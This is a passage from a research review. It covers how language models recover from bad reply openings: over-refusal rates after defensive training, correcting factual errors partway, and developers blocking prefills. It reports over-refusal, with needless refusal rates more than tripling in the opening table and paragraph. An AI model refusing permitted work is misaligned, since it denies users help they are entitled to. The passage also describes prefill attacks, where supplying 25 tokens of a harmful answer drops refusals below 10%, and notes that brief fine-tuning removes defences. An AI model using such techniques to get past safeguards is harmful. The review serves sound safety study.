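| Written decision, judged reply | Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 16.8% |

The written decision increased needless refusals the most. On XSB, another test of these refusals, the simple reward raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 15.6% to 56.8%. *ShallowDefend* calls this "somewhat higher over-refusal", which is an understatement because the rate more than tripled. Half of the training conversations were harmless, and adding more harmless ones reduced needless refusals only slightly.

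The evidence on recovery training is inconsistent. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues write that it often makes models reject harmless requests at double-digit rates, but their figures for Gemma-2-9B show a small fall on XSTest and almost no change on seven general benchmarks. The high rates presumably come from Llama-2, for which they also mention more needless refusals.

In the paper's own method, the inserted marker flagged 6.2% of requests and the probe flagged 0.4%. These rates appear much better, but they leave out the model's own refusals. Gemma-2-9B refuses 14.0% of the same requests without any checks, and the probe can only raise that rate, by at most 0.4 points.

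### Correcting a factual error partway

Almost any harmful opening can end in the same refusal, but each factual error needs its own correction. The model has to notice the mistake and also have the right answer available. When Sok and colleagues supplied the first token of the correct answer, their models still failed to fix more than half of their errors. A model that noticed every mistake would therefore often have nothing better to offer, and could only withdraw the claim. (Chakrabarti's intervention on long answers avoids this difficulty, since it tries to prevent later false claims and leaves the first one in place.)

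In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a model can withdraw a claim it has already made. A grader flags a name, date or other detail in an answer as possibly wrong, and a model writes a continuation that addresses it. Another model then classifies the continuation as maintaining, retracting or correcting the claim. Adding detail to the original claim, as happens in snowballing, counts as maintaining it.

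The label "correct" means only that the model offered a replacement, even a vague or uncertain one. If the grader flags a true date and the model replaces it with a false one, the continuation still gets that label. To know whether these corrections help, we would need to fact-check the text before and after each correction and count the true claims the model abandons, just as we would count needless refusals.

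*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model immediately writes the first words of a reply and a larger model in the cloud takes over. The larger model sometimes has to continue from a false opening that it didn't write. The system has outside help in finding the error, and the paper notes that studies have generally found that models need external feedback to correct themselves well.

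The designers specified how the larger model should recover from a bad opening instead of relying on its usual behaviour. By default, it begins with the word "Correction:", fixes the error in one sentence and then answers the question. It can also change course with a bridging sentence of at most twelve words, or make a joke of the mistake. On the consistency view, the explicit label helps because text that contradicts the opening is what fits after "Correction:". The same tendency that would have led the model to defend the error now helps it correct the error.

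A model may change its answer more easily if it hasn't written it down. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their activations without producing text. In 32% of cases on multiple-choice questions, these models settled on one option for at least three steps and then switched to another. The option they dropped was usually the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question, and 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer.

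The paper reports 34% higher accuracy when the model changed its answer, and attributes this to the revision. But the comparison is between different questions, so the model may have changed its answer more often on questions it was going to get right anyway. Nobody trained these models specifically to change their answers, so the result shows that early answers needn't be final, but it isn't yet a remedy for errors in written text.

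### What current developers allow

A developer can also prevent users from supplying an opening. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, but Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software company Agno. The changelog also reports that requests ending with a partly written reply had been failing, sometimes without warning.

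According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, returns an error if it contains a prefill, as it did with Fable 5.1. The guide tells developers to put their instructions in the system prompt instead. Users also can't turn off the model's thinking.

Blocking prefills removes the most direct way to force a bad opening, but it doesn't teach the model to recover from one. The model could still begin badly by chance or because of something in the request. Blocking prefills also makes recovery harder for outsiders to measure. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues could supply the first 100 tokens of a reply to Claude Sonnet 4, but researchers can't repeat that test on Fable 5.2 with a prefill.

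Anthropic runs Fable 5.2 with separate safety classifiers, so it doesn't rely only on the model to stop. Developers can have some declined requests retried on another Claude model. Anthropic also mentions refusals that arrive in the middle of a response, so its systems can end an answer after it has begun. These safeguards can make mistakes. In September 2026 the company resumed charging for refusals that come before any output, but only in three categories where it measures few false positives.

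None of this applies to open models, because whoever runs the model can choose its opening. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, and found that supplying 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. They acknowledge that their own defence has the same limit, since a person who controls the software can switch off the checks. Recovery training does stay in the model's parameters, but 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning undid most of its effect in Gemma-2-9B.
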